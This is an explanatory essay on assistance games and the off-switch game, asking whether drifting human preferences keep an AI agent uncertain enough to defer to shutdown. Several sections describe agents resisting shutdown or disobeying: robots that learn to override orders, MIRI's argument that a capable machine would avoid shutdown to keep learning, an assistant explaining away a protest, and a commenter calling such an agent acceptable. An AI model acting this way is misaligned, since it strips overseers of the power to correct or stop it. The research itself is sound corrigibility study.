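# Does ongoing change in human preferences keep assistance agents uncertain and willing to defer?

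## Why uncertainty about a person's wishes can make a machine accept shutdown

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without fully knowing what the person wants. The two share the person's reward, which the person knows and the machine has to infer from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 with AI systems in mind whose objectives nobody can write down correctly in advance. Its best-known result is that a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to know. That reason can weaken as the machine learns the person's preferences, but those preferences also change, so the machine may always remain somewhat uncertain.

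The usual way to build an AI system is to give it an objective and let it find the actions that achieve it. Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley group, calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and he thinks it unworkable outside the laboratory. A capable machine with a fixed objective has grounds to resist shutdown whatever the objective is, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. Russell proposes three principles in its place, which first appeared in this form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

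1. The machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first assistance game, which is still called CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. A machine that used it naively would watch a person make coffee every morning and learn to get coffee for itself. In CIRL the machine's objective is always the human's reward, so it would learn to make coffee for the person.

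The game has a human, a robot and a world that passes through a series of states. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) assigns a number to each combination of state, human action and robot action. The reward parameter θ determines how much the human values each outcome. It is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. In every round, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward, and then the world moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward.

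The robot has a probability distribution over θ, called its belief, which it updates as the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and this belief. Under these strategies, what the robot has learned about the person affects its actions only through its belief.

A small example shows how human behaviour serves as evidence. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly better. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, for a value of 1.04, and a robot that took this at face value would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that interprets the choice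 as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she does better by teaching the robot what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes her behaviour as pedagogic, because she picks actions for what they convey, and the robot's as pragmatic, because it interprets them accordingly.

### The off-switch game

The argument about shutdown needs only a simple assistance game with a single round. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot one candidate action, whose value to the human is U. U takes the place of θ, so the human knows it and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which by convention is worth 0.

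| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is a form of deference, which means leaving a decision to the human when the agent could act without asking. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the model applies to any such decision, whether or not it involves a literal switch.

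Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. The robot's only aim is her benefit, and she stops the action only when it would harm her. The robot therefore does at least as well by deferring to her as it would by deciding alone. This holds even when the robot is highly confident that the action is good, because her decision gives it free information, which never hurts a decision-maker who can use it.

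Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if the human's veto depends on U. Suppose a random process, such as lightning, replaced the human and let the action through with probability p regardless of its merits. Waiting would then be worth pU on average, and the robot would always do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the reason by the deference incentive Δ, the expected gain from letting the human decide over the best choice the robot could make alone. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Then

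Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Their Theorem 1 covers the rational human, for whom the expression becomes

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) } ≥ 0.

The first quantity in the braces is the good a robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, waiting is strictly better than either.

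Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. Its incentive to wait is −U(1 − π(U)) when U is positive and U·π(U) when U is negative. (The published equation swaps these two cases, but the corollary still holds.) Neither expression can be positive, and both are zero only if the human never errs. A robot that is certain of a person's preferences will therefore wait only if that person is perfectly rational, and even then it is indifferent between waiting and not waiting.

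### How fast the incentive shrinks

Theorem 1 guarantees the sign of Δ but says little about its size. Let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that μ is its best guess and σ its uncertainty. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the cumulative probability. Averaging U over the cases in which a rational human allows the action, and subtracting max{μ, 0}, gives

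Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

The paper plots the incentive Δ but doesn't print its formula, which follows from Theorem 1 in a couple of lines. With μ = 1, Δ is about 0.083 at σ = 1, 0.004 at σ = 0.5 and two millionths at σ = 0.25. Most of the incentive has therefore gone by σ = 0.5, when the robot is still far from certain and assigns a probability of more than 2 per cent to the action being harmful. But when the decision is a close call, with μ = 0, the incentive is roughly 0.4σ and declines only in proportion to the uncertainty.

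A tiny positive Δ satisfies the theorem but would give the robot little reason to wait in practice, because the theorem assumes that asking for the human's attention does not reduce the payoff. If a question lowers the pair's payoff by 0.01, in the same units as Δ, the robot with σ = 1 still waits but the robot with σ = 0.5 goes ahead. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results require feedback that does not reduce the payoff.

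### When the human makes mistakes

Real people misjudge things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational human, who errs often when little is at stake and seldom when much is: π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. For a normal belief and any smooth π, their Theorem 2 is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own choice, either by stopping an action it favoured or by permitting one it would have dropped. The second term is what the robot would lose on average from being overruled if this were unrelated to U, as it would be if lightning caused it. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on U. The derivative π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises as the action gets better. The robot's gain from that responsiveness is proportional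 to σ², the variance of its own belief, because a more uncertain robot has more to learn from the human's decision.

The theorem follows from a standard identity for normal variables, which turns E[U·π(U)] into μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max{μ, 0} leaves the two terms above, whichever sign μ has. As the noise vanishes, π becomes a step at zero, E[π′(U)] becomes the density of the belief at zero, which is φ(μ/σ)/σ, and Pr(C) becomes Φ(−|μ|/σ), so the theorem reduces to the formula for the rational human.

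When a person makes occasional mistakes, a robot that has learned enough can do better by acting without asking. Suppose μ = 1 and β = 0.25, which describes a fairly reliable person: less than 2 per cent of the time, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1. Numerical integration of the formula (the figures are not in the paper) gives Δ, the incentive to defer, as about 0.059 at σ = 1, but about −0.020 at σ = 0.5 and −0.022 at σ = 0.25. With a perfect human, the incentive only shrinks towards zero as the robot learns. Acting without asking is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. It is more worrying when the passenger is an adult and the car is wrong about what it thinks it knows.

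Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the effect of making a robot more uncertain about its user's wishes. The robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Uncertainty beyond that level made it defer more but reduced its usefulness, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose among. Much of the appeal of changing preferences is that they would give the agent a real reason to be uncertain, which works better than adding uncertainty artificially.

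### Deference and corrigibility

Deference is narrower than corrigibility, which is an agent's readiness to accept shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the research literature. Under its definition, a corrigible agent must not only obey a shutdown switch but also avoid deceiving its programmers and preserve their ability to correct it, even when it builds other agents. It should also repair or at least report broken safety measures.

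They also doubted that uncertainty about the objective would deliver all this. A machine that must maximize people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still has reason to resist anyone who wants to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty lies within a framework its designers got wrong, and it does not count people's protests as evidence against that framework. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the robot's target is already the human's true utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also notes that the result presupposes an agent that already tries to optimize a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Current systems do not start from that design either. Russell, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, describes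 them as products of imitation, trained on what people have written and said.

Garber and colleagues drop another assumption, that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. In one example, a person wants some files deleted and knows which of two operating systems she has, while her assistant knows which of the two a piece of code suits. Running code for the older system on the newer one does little harm, but the reverse crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's average utility is 1. If it runs code for the older system immediately and waits only with code for the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best strategy, the assistant acts without her approval half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it has the same goals as she does.

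### A parameter that never moves

All of these results also make the simplifying assumption that the person's preferences don't change. CIRL is defined with a *static* reward parameter θ, which is drawn at random once and stays fixed for the whole game. The off-switch game has only one round, so U has no time to change. In a longer game with a fixed θ, the robot keeps collecting evidence about the same quantity, so σ falls and Δ falls with it.

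People's preferences, however, change over time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how this happens. Adolescents prize novelty and the approval of their peers, while older adults prize emotionally meaningful relationships. Hunger alters people's patience and willingness to take risks. Many people come to like an option more simply because they chose it. Preference drift is the general name for such change, and in the model it means that θ varies over time, with θ_t its value at time t. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "drift" more narrowly, listing it beside adaptation, learning, reflection and volition as separate ways in which preferences change, whereas the broad sense covers them all.

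How long drift lasts is open to dispute. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a learning method for users whose tastes shift, rejects endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic, arguing that people change rapidly for a while and then settle. The paper assumes this in its experiments and does not test it. If it is right, drift may renew an agent's uncertainty only occasionally, with long stable periods in which the agent learns the current preferences.

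On the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a machine that learns from behaviour must eventually learn everything behaviour can reveal, and would then have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not follow if one allows for "drift in preferences". He did not develop the idea, and he granted that a system with no uncertainty left would not need an off switch. Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the important open problems for assistance games.

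The formulas for Δ let us examine the suggestion precisely. Δ falls steeply as σ falls, so we need to ask whether a changing θ keeps σ large enough to sustain Δ. Changing preferences also raise two other problems. The person who presses the switch today may regret it next month, and an agent that can influence what people want might achieve its objective better by changing θ than by satisfying it.

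## An agent that learns a fixed preference over many rounds

The simplest way to extend the off-switch game is to repeat it while θ stays fixed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a game of this kind, in which a robot gradually learns what a person wants from her orders. Their results show what happens to deference when preferences do not drift.

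### Orders as evidence

In each round the human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. The value of an action to the human is θᵀφ, where φ lists the action's features and θ gives the weight she attaches to each. For making coffee, the features might be the coffee's strength, its heat and how long it takes to make. As in any assistance game, only she knows the weights. She is noisily rational and gives each possible order with probability proportional to e^(value/β).

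Milli and colleagues call the general model a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here, the hidden part includes θ. They prove their main results for a simpler version in which every round offers a new set of actions, unaffected by what happened before. The robot sees the human's orders whatever it does, so it never has to give up reward to learn.

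In the off-switch game, the robot obtains the human's judgement only by letting her make the final decision. A supervised robot receives the human's order before making the final decision itself, so it can use the order as evidence about θ and still disobey it.

The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the human's order in a given round. It defines the autonomy advantage as the average amount by which the robot's choice beats the order:

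A_n = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action] in round n.

The paper uses Δ for the autonomy advantage, which is the gain from overriding the human, not the deference incentive. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any robot that improves on the human's orders must sometimes disobey them.

The best robot computes the average of θ under its current belief and takes the action with the highest value for that average (Theorem 1). Values are linear in θ, so this is also the action with the highest expected value. The robot could obey every order, so its best policy is at least as good as always obeying. The autonomy advantage is therefore never negative, and it is zero in every round only if the best robot always obeys.

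By Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its autonomy advantage approaches its maximum, the difference in value between what a perfect human would order and what this human does order. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best available, because it eventually follows only those orders, which it would have chosen anyway.

Under Theorem 3, the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Each order from such a human rules out every θ for which some other action would have been better. The remaining values of θ may differ in many ways, but the action most recently ordered is best under all of them, and therefore under their average. So the robot obeys even if it knows very little about the human's preferences.

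The robot also obeys a rational human when it knows her preferences fully, because her order then matches its own choice. It therefore keeps obeying her as it learns, but her orders become less useful because they give it less new information. Once it can predict them, it would lose nothing by acting before she spoke, like a robot that is certain of U in the off-switch game.

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a surprising order could mean either that the robot is wrong about θ or that she has slipped. Early on, the robot's estimate of θ is poor, so its own error is often the more likely explanation. After hundreds of consistent orders, a slip is usually more likely, and the robot acts on what it thinks she meant.

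### How obedience falls in simulation

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, the value that makes the orders so far most probable. This estimate takes less computation than the average under a full belief about θ. At the start of each run, they drew θ from a standard normal distribution with ten dimensions, one for each feature. Each round had ten possible actions with randomly drawn features, and β was 2.

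The paper proves that such a robot follows the human's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice, provided the robot's estimate of θ is allowed to be large enough. It refuses the first order only if no θ would make it the best choice. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The robot would not carry out the middle action, because any weights that make it better than one of its neighbours make it worse than the other.

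As the orders accumulated, the autonomy advantage rose to its maximum and obedience fell, until the robot followed only the optimal orders. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings, which is not in the paper, suggests that the human's order was the best of the ten slightly less than half the time. The robot therefore ended up disobeying more often than it obeyed. With a less rational human, the eventual gain from autonomy was larger but took longer to arrive because her orders were noisier evidence.

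A designer could slow the decline in obedience by making the robot obey blindly for an initial period, or with a probability that shrinks to zero. Milli and colleagues show that the robot keeps its full long-run advantage under either rule, so it still does not stay obedient in the long run. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

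### The objection of fully updated deference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject uncertainty as a route to corrigibility because of the same decline. Their objection, known as fully updated deference, is that an agent that has learned all it can about human preferences has no further reason to defer. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

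In the post's example, a machine has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine treats this as strong evidence against the blue paperclip theory. It can now guess between the other two theories, make half red paperclips and half yellow staples, or shut down and let people pursue what they want.

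Suppose the best achievable result is worth 1, and a product suited to one of two equally likely theories is worthless under the other. Guessing and splitting are then each worth 1/2 on average, so shutdown is better if people would achieve more than 1/2 by themselves. With a thousand equally likely theories, they would only need to achieve more than 1/1000, which is why a machine with very wide uncertainty seems so likely to accept shutdown.

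But the machine can also avoid shutdown, find out which theory is true and then act on it. If finding out uses up c of the achievable value, this option is worth 1 − c however many theories there are. Shutdown is better only if people would achieve more than 1 − c without the machine, and a machine far more capable than they are would not expect that. It also doesn't need to finish learning before it resists shutdown. Yudkowsky points out that it can foresee a time when it has collected all the useful evidence, and will protect itself now so that it can act then.

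The off-switch game leaves this option out because it has one round and one source of information, the human's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who created the game, warned that an agent with other ways to get the same information might prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

Uncertainty that the agent can never resolve would not restore the incentive to defer. The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an agent that expects no further evidence averages over the remaining possibilities and maximizes the result, exactly as if it had a single known objective. On this account, an agent is cautious because of the information it still expects to gain. The post measures this by how far the agent expects its belief to move over the next m steps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of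 how badly one probability distribution approximates another. According to the post, this quantity soon falls towards zero for an agent that learns as it acts, and a comment on the post explains that its sum over all time is finite.

It is hard to keep the human's behaviour informative about her preferences while preventing the agent from learning them. If her behaviour reveals her preferences, the agent can learn them by watching her. Otherwise, her decision to press the switch is no better than chance as a guide to what she prefers.

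Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself an action, and that the off-switch theorem applies to it. If the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, people may well object to its staying on, so it should ask them. His reply works if the human is rational. A rational human presses the switch only if the whole plan, including everything the machine would later learn and do, is worse than shutdown, and a machine that trusts her judgement will comply. The objection therefore works only if the machine believes she may have misjudged the plan. A very capable machine would have reason to believe this, since few people could evaluate years of another agent's future learning.

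### Whether it is harmful for the agent to stop deferring

An agent that stops deferring does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the best robot disobeys only when it expects disobeying to benefit the person, and on average it does. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that a fully informed agent would prevent people from shutting it down, but considers this acceptable if the agent's beliefs about their preferences are sound. The commenter calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible".

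The same point applies to the machine with three theories. If one of them is true and the machine interprets human behaviour correctly, it is right to expect that people would be worse off if they shut it down. A patient machine also has good reason not to stop learning too early. If it had a million years, a century of further investigation would use a ten-thousandth of its time. The investigation would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in ten thousand chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards.

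People want an off switch, however, mainly in case the machine's beliefs are wrong. Suppose that all three of its theories are wrong because people want neither paperclips nor staples. More evidence will lead it to choose the least bad theory and pursue it with confidence. Being uncertain about which of the three is right does not protect against an error they all share. The procedure for learning values therefore has to reach the right answer in the limit, in which case people have little need to correct the machine. If it settles on a wrong answer, the machine stops deferring just when people need to correct it. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine with a perfect learning rule could safely act without supervision, but that machine still would not let anyone shut it down or edit the rule.

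Russell regards the paperclip example as unfair. The machine is certain of something terrible only because its designers gave zero probability to every preference except those for three kinds of office supplies, and no sensible designer would do that. He adds that a small error need not be a disaster, since a machine that pursued slightly wrong preferences but delivered 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would probably still leave people far better off than they could be unaided.

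That figure assumes that the error causes only a small loss of value. A learning rule could describe human preferences almost correctly and still omit something people care about enormously. Yudkowsky believes that every rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values, so a machine that maximized the result would destroy everything people care about. According to the post, the two men's disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's reasoning holds unless this can happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

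Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave the worry some early support by constructing scenarios in which errors in the reward model remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the assumptions behind the off-switch result, an adviser on the project gave a more everyday example. If an assistant is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream and she asks for chocolate, it may only conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

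*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that does not always do what people want is still far from one that causes an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to. An order to shut down is a credible signal of what people want, and an agent that cares about their preferences would give it weight. This is a reasonable objection to treating every failure of deference as a catastrophe, but it is weaker for an agent like the ice-cream assistant, which hears the protest and explains it away.

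### Repeated play and questions that cost something

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests the off-switch result by changing its assumptions one at a time. In one variation, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions it can propose. The human can either approve a proposal or tell the robot to shut down. In the first round, the robot proposes an action that is worse than shutdown, so she tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the action is bad. But 99 rounds remain and the other action may be good, so the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next. It has disobeyed a direct order to shut down, even though the human is rational and it is trying to help her.

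The problem arises because the human cannot reject an action without also ordering a shutdown, so the robot interprets a shutdown order as only a rejection of the action. The post restores corrigibility by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action but leaves the robot on. The human will then order a shutdown only if no remaining action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to refuse.

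Like the original guarantee, the repair depends on her not making mistakes. Mistakes are more likely in a long game because she has to evaluate plans that run over many rounds and branch depending on her later replies. The post suggests asking her only about small, simple actions that she can judge reliably. A commenter doubts that small actions are always easy to judge, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what the bits would do.

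If the robot asks a small question in every round, the attention it demands from the person grows in proportion to the length of the game. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug or touching a cushion would be safe but practically useless. The best robot therefore acts without asking when it is fairly sure what the person wants.

The formula for Δ gives an idea of how soon this happens. Suppose that a new action comes up each round, that its value to the human is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that after n rounds the robot's remaining uncertainty about each new action is σ² = 1/(n + 1). A rational human who decided every case would earn the pair about 0.4 per round on average, and the robot would earn about 0.4√(1 − σ²) by itself. The average incentive to defer is the difference, or roughly 0.2σ² once σ is small. It is about 0.02 after 9 rounds and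 0.002 after 99. (These figures combine the off-switch formula with standard Bayesian learning and come from none of the works discussed.)

If θ is fixed and each question reduces utility by 0.01, asking about every action stops being worthwhile after about 20 rounds. A robot that asks only when the expected benefit outweighs that loss can continue for much longer, but about an increasingly narrow range of close decisions. After 99 rounds it would ask about roughly 7 per cent of actions, and it would not stop entirely until about round 1,600.

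*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that acts without asking but still shuts down if someone tells it to. A robot that disobeys a shutdown order typically pauses or looks for more information instead of carrying out the plan the human has just rejected. The post therefore suggests that researchers treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and try to determine which approximate forms are safe enough. One commenter is not convinced that assistance games would provide such a form, because they let people correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but not the assumptions it uses to form those beliefs.

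### When behaviour cannot tell two goals apart

Even with a fixed θ, learning sometimes stops before the agent is certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes, one wide and one tall. The human knows which shape she wants. She has placed the first block, and the robot has put another on top of it. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

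Suppose the robot interprets her moves as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her next block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore twice as probable under the wide shape. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side its probability becomes

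2b/(1 + b).

Making the human more rational cannot raise this inference ceiling, because even a perfectly rational builder of the tall shape would place her block at the side half the time. If b is 1/4, for instance, the robot's probability for the correct shape rises only to 2/5. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong structure.

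She could try placing her own block on top instead. That would be a mistake for anyone building the wide shape, so the robot would become confident that she wants the tall one and complete it. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she can do will get her the wide shape, so the paper calls the robot "short-term incorrigible". The robot learns from her actions and has the right goal, but none of her actions can correct it in time. The paper uses the word to describe whether a person can steer the outcome, and the example contains no off switch.

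Repetition would solve the problem in this particular case. If she wanted the same shape in a second build and again placed her block at the side, the evidence would double the odds once more, from 2 to 3 against the wide shape to 4 to 3 in its favour. The robot would then finish the right structure, at the price of one failure. (The calculation extends the paper's formula to a second build.)

If the two goals had exactly the same set of best actions, the robot would stay uncertain forever, but this would not make it defer. Every action a rational human took would be equally probable under both goals, so the robot would learn nothing from watching her. For example, she would place the very first block whichever shape she wanted. If all her actions were like this, the robot would build whichever shape it had considered more likely at the outset, because nothing she did could tell it which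 one she wanted.

In the paper's solution, the human chooses moves that convey her goal, and the robot interprets them that way. A person who wants the tall shape can start with either placement, so she loses nothing by always choosing the top. A block at the side then unambiguously means the wide shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain after a single move and completes the right structure from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. The method guarantees this certainty and correct response only in games where every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it.

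## A preference that drifts on its own

Signals about a fixed preference stay relevant, but if θ drifts, old signals lose their relevance and the robot has to keep learning. The simplest case is exogenous drift, which the robot's actions cannot affect. For example, a person's taste in coffee might change with age, whatever her household robot does.

Hadfield-Menell's suggestion that drift could stop a machine from running out of uncertainty can be tested with a small model that combines the off-switch game with standard results about tracking a moving quantity. This combination does not come from the literature, and figures without a named source are calculated from the model.

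### The model

In each round the robot has one action it could take. The action is worth θ_t to the human and shutdown is worth 0, so θ_t does the job that U did in the off-switch game. The robot has the same three options as before. Between rounds her preference changes:

θ_{t+1} = ρθ_t + noise of variance q.

The robot also receives one signal per round, equal to θ_t plus noise of variance r, regardless of what it does. All the noise is normally distributed, and the robot knows ρ, q and r.

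The number ρ determines how long a change lasts. If ρ = 1, every change is permanent and θ follows a random walk. If ρ is slightly below 1, θ is mean-reverting, which means it wanders but tends to return to its long-run average, here zero. Setting ρ = 1 and q = 0 gives a fixed θ.

Statisticians call a random walk observed through noise the local level model, which *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) describes as the simplest of its family. Losey and O'Malley (2018) applied the same idea to human preferences in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*. Their robot arm carries a cup of coffee and is uncertain whether its user minds the cup passing over her laptop or her table. She corrects the arm by pushing it, and it treats each push as a noisy signal about her preferences. The paper calls those preferences "noisily constant" because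 people who don't know exactly what they want may alter their preferences without meaning to. However, the simulated users' preferences never changed in the experiments, so the results support tracking uncertainty but do not test how well the robot follows real drift.

### The uncertainty floor

The best way to track θ in this model is the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates an estimate and its variance after every signal. Let M be the variance of the robot's belief just before a signal arrives. The signal reduces the variance to Mr/(M + r). Drift then multiplies it by ρ² and adds q, so the variance before the next signal is

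M′ = ρ²·Mr/(M + r) + q.

The content of the signal does not appear in this equation. Losey and O'Malley point out that, before a person makes a correction, the robot can work out how uncertain it will be afterwards. In the model, therefore, a long run of consistent behaviour makes the robot no more confident than a long run of erratic behaviour would.

With a fixed θ, only the first step changes anything, and after n signals the variance is roughly r/n. With drift, the variance falls until each signal removes just as much uncertainty as the drift adds. For a random walk, setting M′ = M gives M² − qM − qr = 0, and so

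M = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

*Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), which is about tracking the rate at which events occur, gives the same formula. This M is the uncertainty floor, the level below which the robot's uncertainty about the current θ cannot fall while θ keeps drifting. (Just after a signal the variance is a little lower, at M − q, but the robot has to make its next decision after the preference has moved again.)

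If q = 0.01 and r = 1, a typical change between rounds is a tenth as large as the error in a typical signal, and the floor is about 0.105. A variance that starts at 1 falls to 0.108 after 20 signals and hardly changes afterwards. With a fixed θ, it would fall to 0.048 after 20 signals and 0.001 after 1,000.

The floor exists regardless of these numbers. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that the filter's uncertainty converges to a unique steady state under fairly general conditions. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating the risks of AI systems, proves that for a single drifting quantity, the variance converges to a finite limit above zero, whatever its starting value. It also cautions that such a simple model is unlikely to describe a complex deployment exactly.

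When q is small, M is close to √(qr), so the robot's standard deviation is proportional to the fourth root of q. Making the drift variance 100 times smaller reduces the standard deviation only by a factor of about three, so even very slow drift keeps the robot noticeably uncertain. So far, this supports the idea that changing preferences could sustain deference.

### Why a floor on uncertainty is not enough

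Δ depends on the robot's best guess μ as well as on its uncertainty. When the variance is at its floor of 0.105, the robot's standard deviation is 0.32. With that uncertainty, letting a rational human decide is worth 0.13 if μ = 0, but only about 0.0001 if μ = 1, because an action that looks that good is almost never harmful. We therefore need to know how often the robot's estimate is close enough to zero for its uncertainty to matter.

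Suppose that θ has mean zero and variance V over the situations the robot may face. A rational human who decides every case obtains max{θ, 0}, which averages √V/√(2π). A robot that decides alone obtains max{μ, 0} on average. Its estimates vary less than θ does, because they miss the part of θ that it does not know. Their variance is V − M, so the robot's average is √(V − M)/√(2π). The difference is the average deference incentive:

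average Δ = (√V − √(V − M))/√(2π).

If V is much larger than M, this is close to M/(2√(2πV)), so a constant M is worth less and less as V grows.

Under a random walk, V grows without limit because each round adds q to it. If V starts at 1, with q = 0.01 and r = 1 as before, the average Δ is 0.015 after 100 rounds, 0.006 after 1,000 and 0.002 after 10,000. The average Δ falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√t. For a fixed θ, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so permanent drift slows the decline but does not stop it.

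If a person's feelings about spicy food drift for decades, she will probably come to love it or loathe it. Her robot will always be uncertain about how strongly she feels, but it can determine whether to order her a curry.

The incentive sometimes recovers, because a random walk is certain to return to zero eventually, and Δ is back at 0.13 whenever the robot's estimate gets there. But the returns become rarer over time. A random walk that starts at zero changes sign about 20 times in its first 1,000 rounds and only about 640 times in its first million.

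### Preferences that return to an average

Few preferences grow without limit, so mean reversion is usually the more plausible assumption. It keeps V constant at q/(1 − ρ²). The floor is now the positive solution of

M² + (r(1 − ρ²) − q)M − qr = 0.

If V and r are both 1, the middle term is zero and M is √(1 − ρ²). The table applies this formula to three speeds of drift. Its second column gives the time it takes for a departure from the average to shrink by half.

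| Persistence ρ | Half-life in rounds | Floor M | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.436 | 0.099 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

Before the robot has learned anything, the average Δ is 0.399. With ρ = 0.99 it falls to 0.029 and stays there, whereas with a fixed θ it would fall to 0.0002 after 1,000 signals. The remaining incentive is 7 per cent of the original, but nearly 150 times the fixed-θ figure. Hadfield-Menell's suggestion therefore works in this version of the model, at least when the human never errs and demands on their attention carry no penalty.

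Much of this result comes from the assumption that the preference keeps returning to zero, where the person is indifferent between the action and shutdown. If it fluctuates as before but around an average of 2, the floor is still 0.141, but the average Δ drops to 0.003. If it fluctuates around 3, the average Δ is 0.0002, no better than after 1,000 signals about a fixed θ.

### Persistent and decision-relevant uncertainty

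The robot in these examples stays uncertain because drift adds uncertainty as fast as learning removes it. Deference depends on the part of this uncertainty that is decision-relevant, meaning that resolving it could change what the robot does.

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, study the same distinction in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In their model the rewards keep changing in ways the learner's choices cannot affect, so the drift is exogenous. The learner cannot converge on the best behaviour, because the present state changes before the learner can find out everything about it.

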